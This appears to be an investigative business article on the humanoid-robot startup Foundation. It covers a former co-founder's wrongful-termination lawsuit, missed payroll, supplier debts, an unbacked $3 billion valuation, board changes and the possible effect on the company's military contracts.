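On 2 December, LeBlanc sued Foundation and Pathak in Los Angeles County Superior Court for wrongful termination, whistleblower retaliation, defamation and unpaid wages. In his complaint, LeBlanc calls Pathak a "serial fraudster". A federal grand jury has looked into possible criminal misconduct at Synapse, Pathak's previous company, but prosecutors haven't charged him.

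LeBlanc also claims that Pathak fired him for raising concerns with the board about the missed payroll and the house. CNBC had reported in November that Pathak was the board's only member. If that was still so, LeBlanc's complaints about him went only to Pathak himself.

Foundation accused LeBlanc of "embezzlement, misappropriation or fraud" in its termination letter but didn't name a specific incident, according to Faisal, who cites Business Insider's reading of the complaint. LeBlanc denies the accusations. In a press release of 7 December, Foundation said it had dismissed him for cause after an internal investigation into "documented conduct", which it didn't describe. It also said it was confident in its defence.

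No court has ruled on either side's claims. LeBlanc lost his job after asking for the documents, which gives his retaliation claim some support. That support would largely disappear if Foundation could show that its investigation began before he asked. LeBlanc also has a lot to gain, and he helped spread the claim about tests in Ukraine that he later partly withdrew, so his allegations need supporting documents too.

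Startups often pay people partly in shares, and their agreements may let the company cancel those shares or buy them back cheaply after a dismissal "for cause", meaning for misconduct. LeBlanc says his dismissal put his equity at risk. At the $3 billion valuation Foundation was seeking, each 1% of the company would be worth $30 million on paper.

On 30 November, Foundation dismissed the four Los Angeles employees who had reported to LeBlanc. Pathak said the company was moving their work to its San Francisco headquarters. Sethi, the third founder, has also left, but his firm, Tribe Capital, remains a lead investor.

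### Claims by a supplier and a former chief engineer

LeBlanc alleges in the complaint that Foundation owes suppliers and other creditors about $7 million. Two earlier court cases make it more believable that the company was slow to pay, but they account for less than a fifth of the $7 million.

Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, brought the larger case. In 2025, Foundation ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro for a planned 100 robots. Baro sued in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2026, the same month as the late payroll, and claimed $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs, or 57% of the order. Focal News reports that a judge has since issued a ruling in the case.

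Foundation's public target for 2026 was 10,000 robots, but the plan behind Baro's order called for only 100. If the parts in that order were for all 100, they cost $22,000 per robot. That is more than the $20,000 Pathak eventually hopes to charge for a complete Phantom, and it covers only one supplier. Larger orders would lower the cost per robot, but Foundation would need the money to place them.

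Brandon Shrewsbury, the former chief robotics engineer, has a smaller claim. Foundation dismissed him without cause in December 2025, six weeks before he would have completed a year at the company and his first stock options would have vested, giving him the right to buy shares at a fixed price. In July 2026 he asked San Francisco Superior Court to send his dispute over $100,000 in severance and expenses to arbitration, where a private arbitrator would decide it instead of a judge. No decision on his claim appears to be public.

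In February, six months before the first known payroll shortfall, Foundation's then head of people had texted Shrewsbury to apologise for the delay and tell him that the payment was still waiting for Pathak's approval. Foundation may already have been short of cash, or Pathak may simply not have answered the request.

### The $3 billion valuation

CNBC reported that Foundation had been trying to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a $3 billion valuation since at least January. Wilkins later called it a "$3.4 billion" company. Nobody is known to have invested at either valuation, so neither is a market price.

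The amounts below compare that valuation with the money that Foundation is known or alleged to have raised, owed or lent, and with its subsidiary's contracts:

| Item | Amount | $3 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Possible investment from Base Group | $150 million | 20 |
| Total raised, by Sacra's *Foundation* | About $21 million | 143 |
| Debts, as LeBlanc alleges | About $7 million | 429 |
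| Loan to Pathak | $4.6 million | 652 |
| Boardwalk's four contracts in federal records | $3.22 million | 932 |

How much Foundation has raised is uncertain. Reuters, citing the data company PitchBook, put the total at about $11 million, which seems to leave out the money Foundation raised in early 2025. Foundation's cash balance isn't public either, but it is probably low, since the company missed payrolls.

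Investors often pay far more for a startup than its current income would justify, because they are buying a share of its future sales. If Foundation leased out 5,000 Phantoms at $100,000 a year each, it would take in $500 million a year, and a $3 billion valuation would look reasonable. Foundation planned to build 5,000 in 2027, but in late 2026 it was in court over parts for a plan to build 100.

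Ghost Robotics is a less favorable comparison for Foundation. It had already supplied robot dogs to several US military services when LIG Nex1 agreed to buy most of the company at a valuation of about $400 million. Foundation sought a valuation seven and a half times as high, though no service had ordered its humanoid in quantity.

Foundation's best hope of new funding was Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate with ties to the Trump family. Pathak told staff that Base Group might invest $150 million as early as December or January, and that a bridge loan would keep the company running until then. Foundation discussed the loan with three or four venture firms, including Tribe Capital. The investment would be more than 20 times the debts LeBlanc alleges, enough to solve the immediate problem, but a careful investor would want to see the loan documents first and would have to account for the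 lawsuit in the price it offered.

### New directors and advisers

CNBC reported that prospective investors had raised concerns about Foundation's one-man board. In its December release, Foundation announced two new directors but no new financing.

Dmitriy Chebotarev runs Vosht Capital and is Foundation's largest investor, according to the company. Richie Mathews, an executive at a company called Joy, will oversee finance, look for a permanent chief financial officer and prepare a 2027 financial plan. Mathews also wants to add independent directors and rebuild confidence among suppliers.

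Pathak can no longer approve a loan to himself as the sole director. But Chebotarev said the board was "unified in support" of him, and Pathak owned most of the shares as of early December. A majority owner can usually replace directors, so unless the investors have negotiated special rights, the reform depends heavily on his cooperation.

Foundation also said it had three special advisers on defence and governance, but it named only two, Brian Hibbeln and Matt Westbrook. Hibbeln spent more than 30 years in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Westbrook, who is also a shareholder, worked for the US government for 17 years.

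Economy Media reported that a spokesperson for Eric Trump, Foundation's chief strategy adviser, told the Financial Times that Trump had "no involvement" in the company's management, strategic decisions or government contract work. That is hard to reconcile with his job title or with his promotion of the reported $24 million Pentagon deal on Fox Business.

### The effect on Foundation's military work

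Boardwalk probably still holds the government contracts it had when Foundation bought it. When one company buys another, a federal contract normally stays with the company that signed it, and moving it to the new owner requires the government's consent. It isn't clear whether Boardwalk's engineers in Florida also went unpaid.

Missed wages don't automatically end a research contract. Under standard federal terms, the government can terminate one if the contractor stops making enough progress, usually after a written warning and a chance to fix the problem. It can also end a contract because it no longer wants the work. Some research contracts reimburse costs, and a contractor that has fallen behind on its bills may have to pay its staff before it can claim their wages back, so a cash shortage can delay reimbursement.

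The work may stop well before anyone cancels the contract, because a small research award mostly pays for the time of a few engineers. SBIR rules also require the lead researcher to work mainly for the company. If that person leaves over unpaid wages, the company needs a replacement the agency will accept.

Boardwalk may have little federal research left to interrupt, since its Army project ended in 2021 and its NASA award dates from 2023. Foundation's missed payroll doesn't directly threaten the Navy's much larger SquadBot contract, which belongs to IHMC, a separate employer. Foundation has more to lose if Boardwalk's engineers leave, since it based the Phantom MK-1 on their robot Alex, according to CNBC.

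LeBlanc's departure may affect Foundation's military business more than any contract. He was the founder who had served in the Marines, and he had described the company's contacts with Homeland Security and the Israeli military. Hibbeln and Westbrook know how the government works, but they are advisers and would have to rebuild those relationships.

The company has also shifted its emphasis towards industry. In the December release, it said the MK-2 can carry 200 pounds, slightly more than the robot's own weight. It described the MK-2 as a machine for heavy industry and defence, but listed only mines, ports, construction sites and production lines as workplaces. It called its mission "unchanged" and defined it as building the best heavy industrial robots in the world.
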